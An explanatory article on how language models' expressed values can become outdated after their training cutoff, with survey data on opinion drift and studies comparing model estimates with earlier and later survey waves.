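# Frozen training snapshots and outdated values in language models that stay in use for years

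## What does it mean for a language model's values to be frozen?

A language model's values are frozen in the sense that the moral, social and political positions in its answers took shape at some past time, and use alone does not update them. A language model is a program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what is likely to come next. Developers build one by adjusting an enormous number of internal settings until its predictions fit a huge collection of existing writing. After they release it, usually as a chat assistant or a component of other software, those settings mostly stay the same. People go on asking it for facts, opinions and advice for months or years, while public attitudes to marriage, immigration, religion, work and government change.

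Expressed values are the positions that appear in a model's answers, whether or not the model holds any values inwardly. Value staleness is the gap between the attitudes a model expresses, or attributes to a population, and that population's attitudes now.

### One model, several dates

Developers train a model in two main stages. In pretraining, by far the larger stage, the model learns to predict text from a very large collection, much of it from the web. *The Gold in Bias* (Maghool and Ceravolo, 2026) describes the result as general-purpose representations that developers can later adapt to particular tasks. Post-training then shapes how the model answers. In one common form, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate candidate answers and developers use the ratings to train a separate reward model, which scores new answers. Developers then train the language model to produce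 answers that score well. They may also use ratings from another AI system, or written rules about how to handle, say, a contested political question.

Each of these ingredients has its own age. The pretraining data contains no text from after the training cutoff. The raters' judgments date from the months in which they worked, the written rules date from their last revision, and the release comes later still. OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, for instance, but its web text dated from 2016 to 2019, as Lazaridou, Kuncoro and colleagues point out in a revised version of *Pitfalls of Static Language Modelling* (2021). Suppose a company stops collecting text at the end of 2024, hires raters in mid-2025, rewrites its rules that winter and releases the model in spring 2026. Someone who uses it in 2028 gets answers with at least three different ages mixed together. Where the raters or rule-writers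 dealt with a topic, their more recent judgment may override the older text. On topics nobody thought to cover, the attitudes in the text probably remain.

The cutoff also makes the training text seem more recent than it is, because it is the date of the newest document, not the typical one. Lazaridou and colleagues assembled three training sets that reached the end of 2019, starting from the newest documents and working backwards until each set was large enough. Documents from the final two years made up 6.3 per cent of one news collection, 34.8 per cent of a larger one and 14.5 per cent of a set of scientific abstracts, so most of the text in all three was more than two years old at the cutoff. These were research models, and a commercial developer may mix old and new text in other proportions, but a gap between the cutoff and the typical document seems hard to avoid for any model that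 learns from decades of writing.

### Where the worry came from

The concern that models would hold on to old attitudes took shape in 2021, in work by researchers with different interests. Lazaridou and colleagues at DeepMind, an AI laboratory in London, saw a problem with testing models on text from the same years as the training data, because it made the models look better than they would be in use. When the team trained models on text up to September 2017 and tested them on articles from 2018 and 2019, the predictions got worse, and more so the later the article. Proper names caused much of the decline. The model also predicted "MeToo", the name of a movement against sexual harassment, poorly, and the team grouped it with concepts on which public perception had changed. In the revised version of October 2021, they argued that models trained on text from before 2020 could miss shifts both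 in the language around Black Lives Matter, the movement against police violence towards Black people, and in the support for it.

By then Bender, Gebru and colleagues had already made the fuller argument in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, presented in March 2021. They argue that social movements work partly through language, as activists coin terms, describe familiar events in new ways and try to challenge the account that most people take for granted. A model trained on text written before such a change will keep producing the earlier account, and so will any product that relies on it. They called this risk "value-lock", in which the technology "reifies older, less-inclusive understandings", meaning that it treats them as simply how things are.

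A study of Wikipedia found that as Black Lives Matter grew, editors covered shootings of Black people more fully and more quickly. They also wrote and revised articles about earlier shootings, tying separate events into one story. A model with an early cutoff therefore lacks later events and also has older descriptions of the events in its training data. Because it can still describe those earlier events, a user has no particular reason to suspect that the account is dated.

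Bender and colleagues doubted that training on newer text would solve the problem by itself. Movements that get little press coverage barely enter the record, and news outlets tend to favour dramatic or violent scenes over peaceful protest. The team also thought that, at 2021 costs, even large corporations were unlikely to be able to fully retrain their models often enough to keep up. They allowed that smaller rounds of further training might help if someone chose the new text thoughtfully and could check that the model had picked up the new framings.

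In December 2021, Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues at DeepMind included frozen values, which they called "value lock-in", among the 21 risks in *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models*. They borrowed the phrase "frozen moments" from the theorist Donna Haraway to describe technologies that build in a temporary social arrangement. They concluded that developers must keep updating a model with broader and newer data unless they mean it to represent one particular community and time. Their examples of changing norms were that English speakers used to refer to an unnamed doctor or lawyer as "he" by default and now also use "she" or "they", and that Merriam-Webster made the singular "they" its word of the year in 2019.

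The three groups made good arguments, but none of them measured values. Bender and colleagues had evidence that Wikipedia changed, but none that a given model lagged behind it. Weidinger and colleagues did label the wider category, norms that exclude people, an "observed" risk. But the cases they listed, such as software that forces every name into "he" or "she", show a narrow norm at one moment, and none involves comparing a model with public attitudes at two dates. For the claim about time, they relied on the prediction results from Lazaridou and colleagues. But a model can predict the news of 2018 badly because the name Khashoggi (the Saudi journalist whose assassination that year was widely reported) barely appeared in its training data, even if its moral and political positions are current.

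### Old facts, old attitudes and locked-in societies

Outdated knowledge and outdated values have a common cause and are easily confused. Lazaridou and colleagues show why models need fresh information with questions such as whether the United States has ever had a female vice president. The correct answer changed in January 2021, and a user can look it up. Attitudes have no single correct answer, since people disagree, and they usually drift without any event to mark the change. One model can also have current knowledge and outdated values. It might correctly state that Merriam-Webster honoured the singular "they" and, two questions later, write a story in which every surgeon is "he". Adding the fact to its training data would not necessarily change the habit.

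The word "lock-in" has caused more confusion. Weidinger and colleagues use it both for a model whose norms stay fixed while society develops and for the possibility that such a model holds society back by making its norms harder to change. A model that has only fallen behind is stale, and replacing it with a newer one may be enough to fix that. Lock-in fits better as a name for a state of society in which some values or beliefs have become dominant and very hard to change.

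Staleness and lock-in can each exist without the other. A model with ten-year-old attitudes could be used in a country where opinion shifts freely and people don't take its dated answers seriously. In a society that really had locked in its values, even an old model would not be stale, because there would be no newer attitudes for it to miss. Staleness might help cause lock-in if enough people absorbed a model's old positions and repeated them in text used to train the next one. Evidence that models are out of date does not establish this causal claim, which is about people as well as models.

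### What a user can ask for

How staleness shows depends on what the user wants. Sometimes the user wants to know what a population thinks. A student might ask whether the French think their society worries about the environment at the expense of jobs and the cost of living. In the International Social Survey Programme, 46.5 per cent of French respondents agreed or strongly agreed with a statement to that effect in 2010, but only 17.4 per cent did in 2020. The answer "nearly half" would therefore have been right in 2010 but wrong in 2020. These figures appear in *ChronoCulture* (Saha, Khurana and colleagues, 2026), which uses repeated surveys to test whether models can track changing attitudes across 72 countries. This form of staleness is the easiest to study because researchers can check claims about what people believe against surveys.

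At other times the user wants the model's own verdict, such as whether it is rude to describe someone as queer. The word was widely used as a slur, and the LGBT+ community has since reclaimed it as a name for itself, though Weidinger and colleagues stress that the speaker and the setting still matter. A model that learned mostly from older usage might simply say yes. A researcher can't prove that answer false with a survey, but can compare it with how people would answer today, after deciding which people to use for the comparison. Post-training makes this harder, because a developer may train a model not to take sides, which leaves little verdict to compare.

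Often the user simply wants help with a task. A school secretary asks for an enrolment form, and the model drafts one with a line for the mother's name and a line for the father's. The assumption that a family has a mother and a father is never stated as an opinion the secretary could disagree with, so the secretary may notice the problem only when a child's two mothers come to fill in the form. Weidinger and colleagues illustrate the same assumption with an invented exchange in which a model defines a family as a man and a woman who marry and have children. They attribute such answers partly to developers commonly having a model output the single most probable next word, so that the most common view in the training text crowds out the others.

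A model that succeeds at one of these requests may fail at the others. It could report the latest polling on same-sex parents accurately and still draft that form. The relevance of a test result therefore depends on the request. Saha and colleagues found that models capture only part of the change in public attitudes by asking them to estimate the percentage of people choosing each answer. Their finding is directly relevant to the student's question but only loosely relevant to the secretary's.

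### Putting a number on the gap

Measuring how far a model has fallen behind requires a way to calculate the distance between two sets of attitudes. The data usually come from a survey that asks new samples of a country's people the same question every few years. Each round is called a survey wave, and the shares of people choosing each answer make up that wave's response distribution. A model can also produce a distribution by predicting the percentage of people who will choose each answer.

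Saha and colleagues compare two distributions with the normalized Wasserstein distance, which suits questions whose answers run in order, such as from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree". First, add up the shares from one end of the scale, so that each answer has a running total: everyone who chose that answer or an earlier one. Then take the difference between the two running totals at every answer except the last, ignoring minus signs. Add the differences and divide by the number of answers minus one. For K answers, with running totals P and Q,

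W = ( |P(1) − Q(1)| + |P(2) − Q(2)| + … + |P(K−1) − Q(K−1)| ) / (K − 1)

The last answer contributes nothing because both running totals reach 100 per cent there. The general formula allows for uneven spacing between answers, and it reduces to this one when the answers are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. The result ranges from 0, for identical distributions, to 1, for a population that has moved entirely from one end of the scale to the other.

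One of the questions Saha and colleagues quote asked people in Bangladesh whether army rule is a good or bad way to govern the country.

| Answer | 1996 (%) | 2018 (%) | Running total, 1996 | Running total, 2018 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very good | 1.0 | 13.1 | 1.0 | 13.1 | 12.1 |
| Fairly good | 5.8 | 25.9 | 6.8 | 39.0 | 32.2 |
| Fairly bad | 23.1 | 22.2 | 29.9 | 61.2 | 31.3 |
| Very bad | 70.1 | 38.9 | – | – | – |

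The differences add up to 75.6 percentage points, and dividing by three gives 25.2, or about 0.25 on the scale from 0 to 1. Respondents would have to move an average of about three quarters of a step, out of a possible three, to turn the 1996 distribution into the 2018 one. A model that still attributed the 1996 attitudes to Bangladeshis in 2018 would be off by about 0.25. Saha and colleagues class anything up to 0.03 as stable and anything from 0.20 upwards as a very strong shift, and only 390 of their 10,360 comparisons are very strong shifts. The change took 22 years, far longer than most people would keep using one model, so this example illustrates how the measure works but doesn't indicate how outdated a model is likely to get.

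The share calling army rule very or fairly good rose from 6.8 to 39.0 per cent, but "very bad" was the most common answer in both years, so a test that measured only the most common answer would have recorded no change. Among the comparisons in which attitudes had shifted, 68.2 per cent kept the same most common answer. The most common answer can also change when the overall spread of answers barely does. When Americans rated the conflict between the unemployed and people with jobs, the most common answer switched from "not very strong" in 1987 to "strong" in 1992, yet the distance between the two years is just 0.024.

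Averages can also hide polarisation, which the distance measure detects. Suppose half a population answers "fairly good" and half "fairly bad", and some years later its answers are spread evenly over all four options. The average stays the same because people moved away from the middle in both directions, but the distance between the two sets of answers is about 0.17.

The measure treats the step from "very bad" to "fairly bad" as equal to the step from "fairly bad" to "fairly good", which many respondents would dispute. Saha and colleagues also remove "don't know" answers before computing the shares, so a population that became less sure could look unchanged. A large distance between a model's estimate and the latest survey does not by itself show that the model's age is the cause, because the model may never have matched that country in any year. To attribute the distance to age, a researcher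 must also find that the estimate is closer to an earlier survey wave.

The number also doesn't depend on which way opinion moved. In 2021 the worry was that models would preserve less inclusive views, and Weidinger and colleagues wrote of foreclosing social progress. But in Bangladesh, people have become more tolerant of military government. Many people would prefer the answer of a model stuck in 1996, even though it would be badly out of date there.

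## How far can public attitudes move while a model is in use?

Most public attitudes move by less than two percentage points a year, so they change little between a model's training cutoff and the day people stop using it. A few move by twenty points or more in that time, and some of those then move back.

### Three American attitudes

American pollsters have repeated some questions for decades, so their results can be used to measure how fast opinion changes. Since 1996 the polling company Gallup (2026) has asked whether the law should recognise marriages between same-sex couples. Support rose from 27 per cent in 1996 to 71 per cent in 2022, about 1.7 points a year, then fell to 65 per cent by May 2026. Each poll has a margin of error of about four points, so two polls must differ by nearly six points before the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The recent fall only just meets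 that threshold. Mulvihill and Thomson-Deveaux (2026), reporting on the latest poll, say acceptance has flattened and continues to decline among Republicans.

A rate of 1.7 points a year is close to a record for American attitudes. In *Moving a Mountain*, Rosenfeld (2017) compared hundreds of repeated questions from two long-running academic surveys, the General Social Survey and the American National Election Studies, and found that no measured attitude in the United States had changed more, or more quickly, than support for same-sex marriage. In the General Social Survey, support rose from 11.6 per cent in 1988 to 59.2 per cent in 2016, which is also 1.7 points a year. Rosenfeld required at least ten years of data, partly to exclude questions whose subject was itself changing, such as the Vietnam War. The share of Americans who thought the country should have stayed out of that war rose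 from 22.5 to 56.9 per cent between 1964 and 1972, more than four points a year.

Attitudes to abortion are closer to the usual pattern. In 1975, when Gallup (2026) first asked, 54 per cent thought abortion should be legal only under certain circumstances, and 48 per cent thought so in 2026. That is an average fall of about a tenth of a point a year. But the share who wanted abortion legal under any circumstances rose from 25 per cent in 2019 to 35 per cent in 2022 and has stayed near there.

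Attitudes to immigration can shift so quickly that a model's information about them could become outdated while it is in use. Gallup's *June Wave 1* (2026) includes the results since 1965 of a question on whether immigration should increase, decrease or stay at its present level. The share of Americans who wanted a decrease was 28 per cent in 2020, 55 per cent in 2024, 30 per cent in 2025 and 29 per cent in June 2026.

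| Answer | Period | Change (%) | Points per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same-sex marriages should be valid | 1996–2022 | 27 to 71 | +1.7 |
| Same-sex marriages should be valid | 2023–2026 | 71 to 65 | −2.0 |
| Immigration should decrease | 2020–2024 | 28 to 55 | +6.8 |
| Immigration should decrease | 2024–2025 | 55 to 30 | −25 |
| Immigration should decrease | 2020–2026 | 28 to 29 | +0.2 |
| Abortion legal only under certain circumstances | 1975–2026 | 54 to 48 | −0.12 |

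The normalized Wasserstein distance, which compares the full spread of answers, shows the same pattern on immigration. Among people who gave an opinion, the distance between 2020 and 2024 is 0.23, which Saha and colleagues class as a very strong shift. Between 2020 and 2026 it is 0.02, which they would class as stable. A survey run only in 2020 and 2026 would have missed the shift, and many international surveys leave gaps of several years between waves.

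Much of the swing came from Republicans, 88 per cent of whom wanted less immigration in 2024, compared with 48 per cent in 2026. Gallup's *Americans' Support for Immigration Down, Still Strong* suggests that falling illegal immigration, a new administration and different political messages are the likely reasons. The question's wording probably matters as well, because it refers to the "present level" of immigration, which changes. Someone who wants the same number of immigrants every year could answer "decreased" when arrivals are high and "present level" when they are low without having changed their mind.

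### Changing minds and changing generations

Public opinion can change because people change their minds, or because older people die and younger people with different views reach adulthood. Sociologists call the second process cohort replacement, where a cohort is everyone born in the same period.

Cohort replacement can change public attitudes only so fast. If people spend about 60 years as adults, roughly one adult in sixty is replaced each year. If every newcomer supported a policy that everyone leaving had opposed, support would rise by 100/60, or about 1.7 points a year. Support for same-sex marriage rose that fast for 26 years, even though the generations have never been that far apart. In 2026 it stood at 78 per cent among Americans aged 18 to 34 and 52 per cent among those aged 55 and over. With a gap of 26 points, replacement would raise support by only about 0.4 points a year.

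Many people must therefore have changed their minds, and polls of separate generations point the same way. According to The Society Pages, a sociology website, support among Americans born between 1928 and 1945 rose from 17 per cent in 2003 to 31 per cent in 2013. Kranjac and Wagmiller (2021), in *Attitudinal Change, Cohort Replacement, and the Liberalization of Attitudes about Same-sex Relationships*, report that earlier studies found change within cohorts to be a much more important driver than replacement. Their own method separates the two by fitting a line to decades of survey answers:

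attitude = a + b × (survey year) + c × (birth year)

Here b measures how much attitudes shift each year among people born in the same year, so b multiplied by the years elapsed gives the part of the change due to people changing their minds. The part due to replacement is c multiplied by the change in the average birth year of the people surveyed, and that average rises slowly.

The two processes can also move attitudes in opposite directions. In Gallup's figures, 57 per cent of the youngest group and 24 per cent of the oldest say that changing one's gender is morally acceptable. Replacement alone should have raised the total by two or three points between 2021 and 2026, but the total fell from 46 to 38 per cent.

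Lasting changes of mind seem to be rare, though. Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, used interviews in which the General Social Survey put the same questions to the same people three times over four years, between 2006 and 2014. For each of 183 questions they predicted a person's third answer from the earlier two:

expected y₃ = α + φβ·y₂ + (1 − φ)β·y₁

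The term β measures how predictable the answers are overall, and φ is the weight on the more recent of the two earlier answers. If people have a settled view and their answers only vary around it, the two earlier answers are equally informative and φ is 0.5. If people change their minds and stay changed, the more recent answer is the better predictor and φ moves towards 1.

For 75 of the 183 questions, Kiley and Vaisey found no evidence of lasting change. One of the others asked whether a woman pregnant as a result of rape should be able to get a legal abortion. Of 2,259 people, 257 gave a different answer at the second interview, and 147 of those kept the new answer at the third. Random variation would have produced about 129, so only about 18 people, under 1 per cent of the sample, seem to have really changed their minds. Gay rights were the clear exception, with lasting change on all six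 questions. Support for legalising marijuana was also rising, but Kiley and Vaisey attribute that change mainly to cohort replacement.

In their method, if an event moves everybody's answers the same way, α absorbs the movement and φ doesn't reflect it, so the study can't rule out swings like the one on immigration. It does suggest a possible explanation, which is that current events can push people with settled views off them all together for a while before they return. That would look much like Gallup's immigration figures from 2020 to 2026, but Gallup interviews different people each time, so its polls can't confirm this. *Change in personal culture over the life course (2023)* also challenges the general finding, arguing from six longer-running panels that adults can keep changing after the formative early years.

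Cohort replacement changes public attitudes too slowly to make a model's values much out of date within a few years of use. Even the 33-point generation gap on changing one's gender shifts overall opinion by only about half a point a year. An event that changes many people's views at once can shift opinion more in a year than replacement does in a decade or two, whether or not those people later return to their old views.

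### How old is a model's text?

Public attitudes start to drift from a model's training text at the training cutoff, and a later release date does not guarantee newer text. Because pretraining is the expensive stage, a developer can reuse a pretrained model, repeat the post-training, and release the result under a new name. The new model may be better at conversation, but its pretraining text is no newer. The new post-training may or may not make up for that.

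A model's effective cutoff, the date up to which it is reliably current on a particular subject, can be earlier than its stated cutoff and can differ between subjects. People go on writing about an event for years, so training data collected soon afterwards will contain a lot about the run-up and very little about the event itself. The data may also include old copies of pages that have since changed. The effective cutoff can occasionally be later than the stated one, if newer material enters in post-training.

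*A Moral Imperative* (Puthumanaillam, Vora and colleagues, 2024) reports an exchange that may show such a gap. In early 2024 the team asked Gemini 1.0 Pro, a Google model with a stated cutoff of early 2023, about the use of race in college admissions. The model answered that the Supreme Court would hear the case against Harvard in 2023, but the justices had heard it in October 2022. The evidence is thin, because the same answer cited a 2020 ruling, "Trump v. Texas", that does not exist.

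The team argued for what they call continual superalignment, which means keeping AI systems, including future ones more capable than people, in line with human values as those values change. In their admissions case study, the model at first declined to take a side. When pressed, it favoured considering race as one factor among many, although the Court had prohibited this in June 2023. When told of the ruling and asked again, it chose race-neutral policies. In the other case study, they asked the model to predict Nvidia's share price in March 2024. It suggested $330 to $350, then $350 to $370 after the team gave it a headline about demand for Nvidia's chips. The actual price was about $875.

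The share price example shows that the model was out of date, but it doesn't involve values. The admissions case comes closer to showing a change in values. However, Puthumanaillam and colleagues used the law as an approximation because people don't agree on values, and they did not measure public attitudes to the policy before or after the ruling. Abortion shows why that approximation is risky. In 2022 the Supreme Court ended the constitutional right to abortion. Just after a draft of the ruling leaked that May, Gallup found that 53 per cent of Americans wanted abortion legal in all or most circumstances, the first majority in that series. A model adjusted to follow the law would have moved away from public opinion.

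How long a model stays in use depends partly on who controls it. A company that runs a model on its own computers can switch it off when it chooses. Developers of "open-weight" models publish the models' internal settings for anyone to download, so they cannot recall the copies. A hospital that has tested its software with a particular model might also have good reasons to keep using that model.

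### A worked example

Suppose a model has a training cutoff in mid-2023, is released in spring 2024, and is retired in mid-2026. It is in use for a little over two years, but its newest training text is three years old by the end. Suppose also that it perfectly reproduces the polls at its cutoff, which real models may not do. The expected drift is then the yearly rate of change in the polls multiplied by the years since the cutoff. The table compares this estimate with what Gallup's polls recorded.

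| Answer | Points per year | Expected drift at release | Expected drift at retirement | Poll, 2023 to 2026 (%) | Actual drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same-sex marriages should be valid | +1.7 | +1.3 | +5 | 71 to 65 | −6 |
| Immigration should decrease | +6.8 | +5 | +20 | 41 to 29 | −12 |
| Abortion legal only under certain circumstances | −0.12 | −0.1 | −0.4 | 51 to 48 | −3 |

The rates for marriage and abortion are long-run rates, and the rate for immigration is from 2020 to 2024. They give a fair idea of which attitudes are likely to move a lot, but their direction was wrong for marriage and immigration. Extending the past trend to correct an old model would have made it worse on both issues.

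The figures at retirement also don't show how the error changed while the model was in use. On immigration, the unchanged model would have been 14 points too low in June 2024 and 11 points too high a year later.

Older text does not always mean a larger error either. If the model's effective cutoff on all three subjects had been mid-2018, the model would have been closer to 2026 opinion on every question. Gallup's 2018 figures were 67 per cent on same-sex marriage, 29 on immigration and 50 on abortion, compared with 65, 29 and 48 in 2026. This is luck, but it is one more reason not to infer the age of a model's text from the size of its errors.

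Differences between pollsters can be as large as most of the drift in the example. Pew Research Center (2026) found in January that at least 56 per cent of each racial and ethnic group it reported wanted abortion legal in all or most cases. In May, Gallup's figure for all adults was 48 per cent. On immigration, Stanford's *Legal Immigration* cites a September 2025 survey in which 23 per cent wanted less legal immigration. Gallup's June poll, which did not specify legal immigration, found that 30 per cent wanted less.

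### If models are replaced within months

Developers now replace their flagship models within months, so I think drift in most attitudes matters little for people who use the newest model. At the long-run rate for abortion, the training text would be about 33 years old before opinion had drifted more than four points, the margin of error of a single Gallup poll. For same-sex marriage, it would be more than two years old, even at the record pace.

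A shift in attitudes to immigration that took about seven months between 2020 and 2024 took about two months in the following year. A model with a June 2024 cutoff, released that December, would have been 25 percentage points out of date on this issue by June 2025, even if its successor was due the following week. Replacing models faster doesn't help much with a swing like that unless the time between cutoff and release also shrinks and each successor actually learns from newer text.

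Replacement also depends on people switching. A new flagship model changes nothing for someone whose employer's software still calls an older model, or who runs a downloaded copy. Those users may spend years with a model whose training text was already a year old when they started, and as that text ages further, even the slower changes in public attitudes begin to show.

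## Do today's models express the opinions of an earlier year?

Today's models sometimes express the opinions of an earlier year, but less often than the published figures seem to suggest. When researchers ask current models to estimate public opinion in a country, the estimates on average fit the latest survey best. For many individual countries and questions, an older survey fits better, but a model whose estimates were unrelated to the survey year would produce that pattern too. The surveys also end before most of the models' training cutoffs, so they provide little evidence of how outdated models become while in use.

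### How researchers date a model's answers

To find out which year a model's answers resemble, researchers ask the model what percentage of people would choose each answer to a question that a survey has asked in several years. They then look for the survey wave with the most similar distribution of responses. They ask for percentages because a model's repeated answers may not vary the way people's answers do. Three recent studies use this method with the World Values Survey, which has run in seven waves since 1981.

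Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2025), in *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, scored models against waves 5, 6 and 7 of the World Values Survey, which ran from 2005 to 2022, using 75 questions that appear in all three. The score is one minus the normalized Wasserstein distance, so 1 is a perfect match.

Liu and colleagues left most countries out of this comparison because models match many countries poorly, Egypt and Myanmar among them, and a trend in a poor match is hard to interpret. They averaged the answers of all countries and measured how well that average matched each one. They kept a country only if the model's score for it was within 0.02 of the average's score. If the average scored 0.88 against a country, a model that scored 0.87 would pass and one that scored 0.84 would not. They chose the margin so that at least five countries remained.

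Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026), in *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, looked at whole countries instead of averaging over questions. They used the Inglehart–Welzel map, which places societies on two scales. The first runs from traditional to secular-rational values and reflects how important religion, obedience and traditional family norms are to people. The second runs from survival values, where people put economic and physical security first, to self-expression values, where they care more about tolerance, gender equality and taking part in public life.

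Ten survey indicators, which break down into thirteen components, determine a country's position. Each component becomes a distance from the average of all respondents, in standard deviations (a measure of how widely individual answers spread):

component score = ± (country's average − average of all respondents) / standard deviation

The plus or minus sign is chosen so that a higher score always means more secular or more self-expressive. For example, when asked whether homosexuality is justifiable, respondents gave an average of 3.58 on a scale from 1 to 10, with a standard deviation of 3.21, so a country with an average of 5.2 scores about +0.5. The first coordinate is the average of eight components, and the second is the average of five. The same calculation converts a model's percentages into a position on the map, where the average country lies 0.40 from the centre.

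Daryani and colleagues sampled 40 countries, each surveyed at least three times between about 1999 and 2023. They asked each of four models every question ten times: Claude Opus 4.8 from Anthropic, GPT-5.5 from OpenAI, Gemini 3.6 Flash from Google and Qwen3.6-Plus from Alibaba. When the prompt named a country but no year, the models' estimates were on average 0.153 (Gemini) to 0.238 (Qwen) from the country's latest surveyed position. When the prompt named neither, the distance was 0.49 to 0.62. The models therefore distinguished between countries, though four of their five largest errors were on Thailand, South Korea, Japan and Taiwan.

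Saha and colleagues worked at the finest level, one question in one country at a time. ChronoCulture contains 10,360 pairs, drawn from 408 questions in the World Values Survey and the International Social Survey Programme. Each pair matches the oldest and newest available survey years for one question in one country. The six models were GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 from OpenAI, Llama-3.3-70B from Meta, two Qwen models, and DeepSeek-V3 from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

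A model's estimate might be wrong because the model lacks information about a country rather than because it handles dates poorly, so the team first asked every question without a date. For each model, they kept the 75 per cent of question–country pairs in which this undated estimate came closest to the survey result for at least one year, which left about 7,800 pairs.

### Averages favour the newest survey

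Liu and colleagues found that GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 matched wave 7 better than earlier waves. The scores also varied less between countries in the latest wave. They suggest this is partly because the annotators who rate answers in post-training hold present-day moral and social views, and partly because mobile internet and social media have produced far more text in recent years than exists from earlier periods.

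Both explanations are plausible, but Liu and colleagues did not test them. Comparing the same model before and after post-training would help separate them, since only the post-trained version has learned from annotators. The choice of countries may also bias the result. The filter seems to use scores from wave 7, so it would mostly admit countries whose wave 7 answers the models already matched fairly well.

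Daryani and colleagues also found that, on average, all four models came closest to a country's latest survey. Gemini's average distance was 0.155 to the latest survey, 0.186 to the one before and 0.226 to the one before that.

Counting each country separately gives a different result. For each of the 36 countries whose values had measurably changed, Daryani and colleagues found the survey closest to the model's undated estimate. The latest survey was closest for 36 per cent of countries with Claude, 42 per cent with GPT, 56 per cent with Gemini and 58 per cent with Qwen. On average, the closest survey was 7.0 years older than the latest one for Claude, 6.0 for GPT, 4.7 for Qwen and 4.5 for Gemini.

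A model can be closer to the newest survey on average but closer to an older one in most countries, because the average reflects the size of each difference. For example, a model that is closer to the older survey by 0.01 in each of two countries and closer to the newest by 0.10 in a third is closer to the newest on average. Many of Claude's results may be near-ties like those in the first two countries, since its average distance was 0.180 to the latest survey and 0.184 to the previous one.

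In ChronoCulture, too, the models' undated estimates were closest to the newest survey in only 46 to 48 per cent of cases. They were closest to the oldest survey in about 37 per cent and to one from the years between in about 16 per cent. These figures were almost the same for all six models, although the models came from four developers and differed in age and size.

### What a model with no sense of time would score

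Random error alone can make a model's opinions look out of date. The lag can never be less than zero, because the latest survey is the newest one a model can match, so errors in the estimates for a perfectly current model can only add years. A lag of seven years therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a model learned its values in 2011. Daryani and colleagues point out that all four lags are reliably above zero, but this is a very low bar, since a current model with some random error would also show a lag.

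A better comparison is a model that matches one of a country's surveys at random. Of the 36 countries, 14 had four surveys and 22 had three, so such a model would match the latest survey about 30 per cent of the time and be about 1.2 surveys behind on average. Based on the survey dates of 28 of those countries, its average lag would be about 8.3 years.

| Measure | Random match | Claude | GPT | Qwen | Gemini |
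|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest survey is nearest (% of countries) | 30 | 36 | 42 | 58 | 56 |
| Average lag (surveys) | 1.2 | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| Average lag (years) | about 8.3 | 7.0 | 6.0 | 4.7 | 4.5 |

The lags are shorter than chance would produce, so the models lean towards the present. Gemini and Qwen clearly do better than a random match, and GPT is a borderline case. Claude's answers are hard to tell apart from a random match because the uncertainty range for its lag is 4.9 to 9.3 years.

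Saha and colleagues calculated a chance level for one of their models, Llama-3.3-70B. For questions with exactly two surveys, the model's undated estimate was closest to the newer survey 54.6 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent by chance. For questions with three or more surveys, it was closest to the newest 36.3 per cent of the time, against 30.9 per cent by chance. Across both groups, the figures are roughly 46 and 41 per cent. Saha and colleagues correctly report that more than half of undated estimates resemble an earlier year, but random matching would produce an even larger share.

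A model that has learned nothing about dates may match surveys at random, but it may also lean towards the newest one. Over the past two decades, most of the 40 countries moved towards secular and self-expression values, so a model that exaggerates those values everywhere will tend to land near the most recent survey. This may explain why Qwen matched the latest survey more often than any of the other three models, even though it was the least accurate and placed countries too far towards both secular and self-expression values.

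### How much of a change do models reproduce?

A more demanding test is to ask a model about two different years and see whether its estimates move as the population did. Naming a year does little on average to make a single estimate more accurate, but the two estimates together give a measure of change. Saha and colleagues calculate three quantities from the normalized Wasserstein distance:

human shift = distance between the older and the newer survey

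model shift = distance between the model's estimates for those two years

ratio = model shift / human shift

A ratio of 1 means that the model's estimates moved as far as the population's answers. Bangladeshi answers to the question about army rule shifted by 0.25 between 1996 and 2018. For shifts in that range, Llama's median ratio was 0.39. At that ratio, its two estimates for Bangladesh would differ by only about 0.10.

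The larger the real change was, the smaller the share that models captured. The six models had median ratios of 0.60 to 0.95 for moderate shifts (between 0.03 and 0.10), 0.38 to 0.50 for strong shifts and 0.26 to 0.40 for very strong ones. These figures exclude pairs for which a model gave identical estimates for both years, which happened in 10 to 56 per cent of cases, depending on the model and the size of the shift. With those pairs included, no model's median was above 0.46 for any size of shift.

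Saha and colleagues also checked which survey each dated estimate was closest to. When opinion on a question had moved, both of a model's estimates were closest to the same survey year in 80 to 87 per cent of pairs. The older estimate was closest to the older survey, and the newer estimate to the newer survey, in only 9 to 15 per cent. In the remaining 4 to 6 per cent, the matches were reversed.

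A model that did not distinguish between years would give the same estimate twice, so all of its pairs would fall into the first group. If its estimates varied only at random, the right and wrong orders should be about equally common. The right order was two to three times as common as the wrong one, so the models' estimates do reflect when attitudes changed, but only weakly.

Daryani and colleagues found a similar result using the map. To test distance fairly, they needed countries that had moved steadily in one direction, so they calculated each country's "straightness", the straight-line distance between its first and last positions divided by the length of the path it took. Straightness is 1 for a country that never changed direction and close to 0 for one that ended near where it began. Allowing for sampling error, ten countries had clearly direct paths, including Germany, Thailand,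 Canada, Turkey and Brazil. On these ten, Qwen reproduced a median 0.68 of the real movement, GPT 0.58, Gemini 0.56 and Claude 0.45.

Because most countries drifted the same way, a model could get the direction of change roughly right by shifting every society towards secular and self-expression values. To check for this, the team shuffled each model's steps between periods. For example, they might compare a model's step for 2005 to 2012 with the country's actual change from 2012 to 2017. If a model's steps fit the wrong periods as well as the right ones, it has picked up the general trend but not the timing.

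Putting Gemini's steps in the right order raised its score for agreement in direction by 0.12, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Claude's score rose by 0.09, barely more than chance would allow. GPT gained reliably only in the 14 countries with four surveys, where there are more steps to shuffle, and Qwen didn't gain at all. Qwen had come closest to the full distance on the ten direct paths, so a model can appear to track change well by predicting large changes.

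Reversals are harder for models to reproduce, because following the general trend gives the wrong direction. Seven countries seemed to have reversed course. When the team recalculated each country's path with a second, independently designed set of value measures, Vietnam's apparent reversal disappeared. That left Indonesia, India, Jordan, Japan, South Korea and Zimbabwe, so the four models had 24 chances in total to reproduce a reversal.

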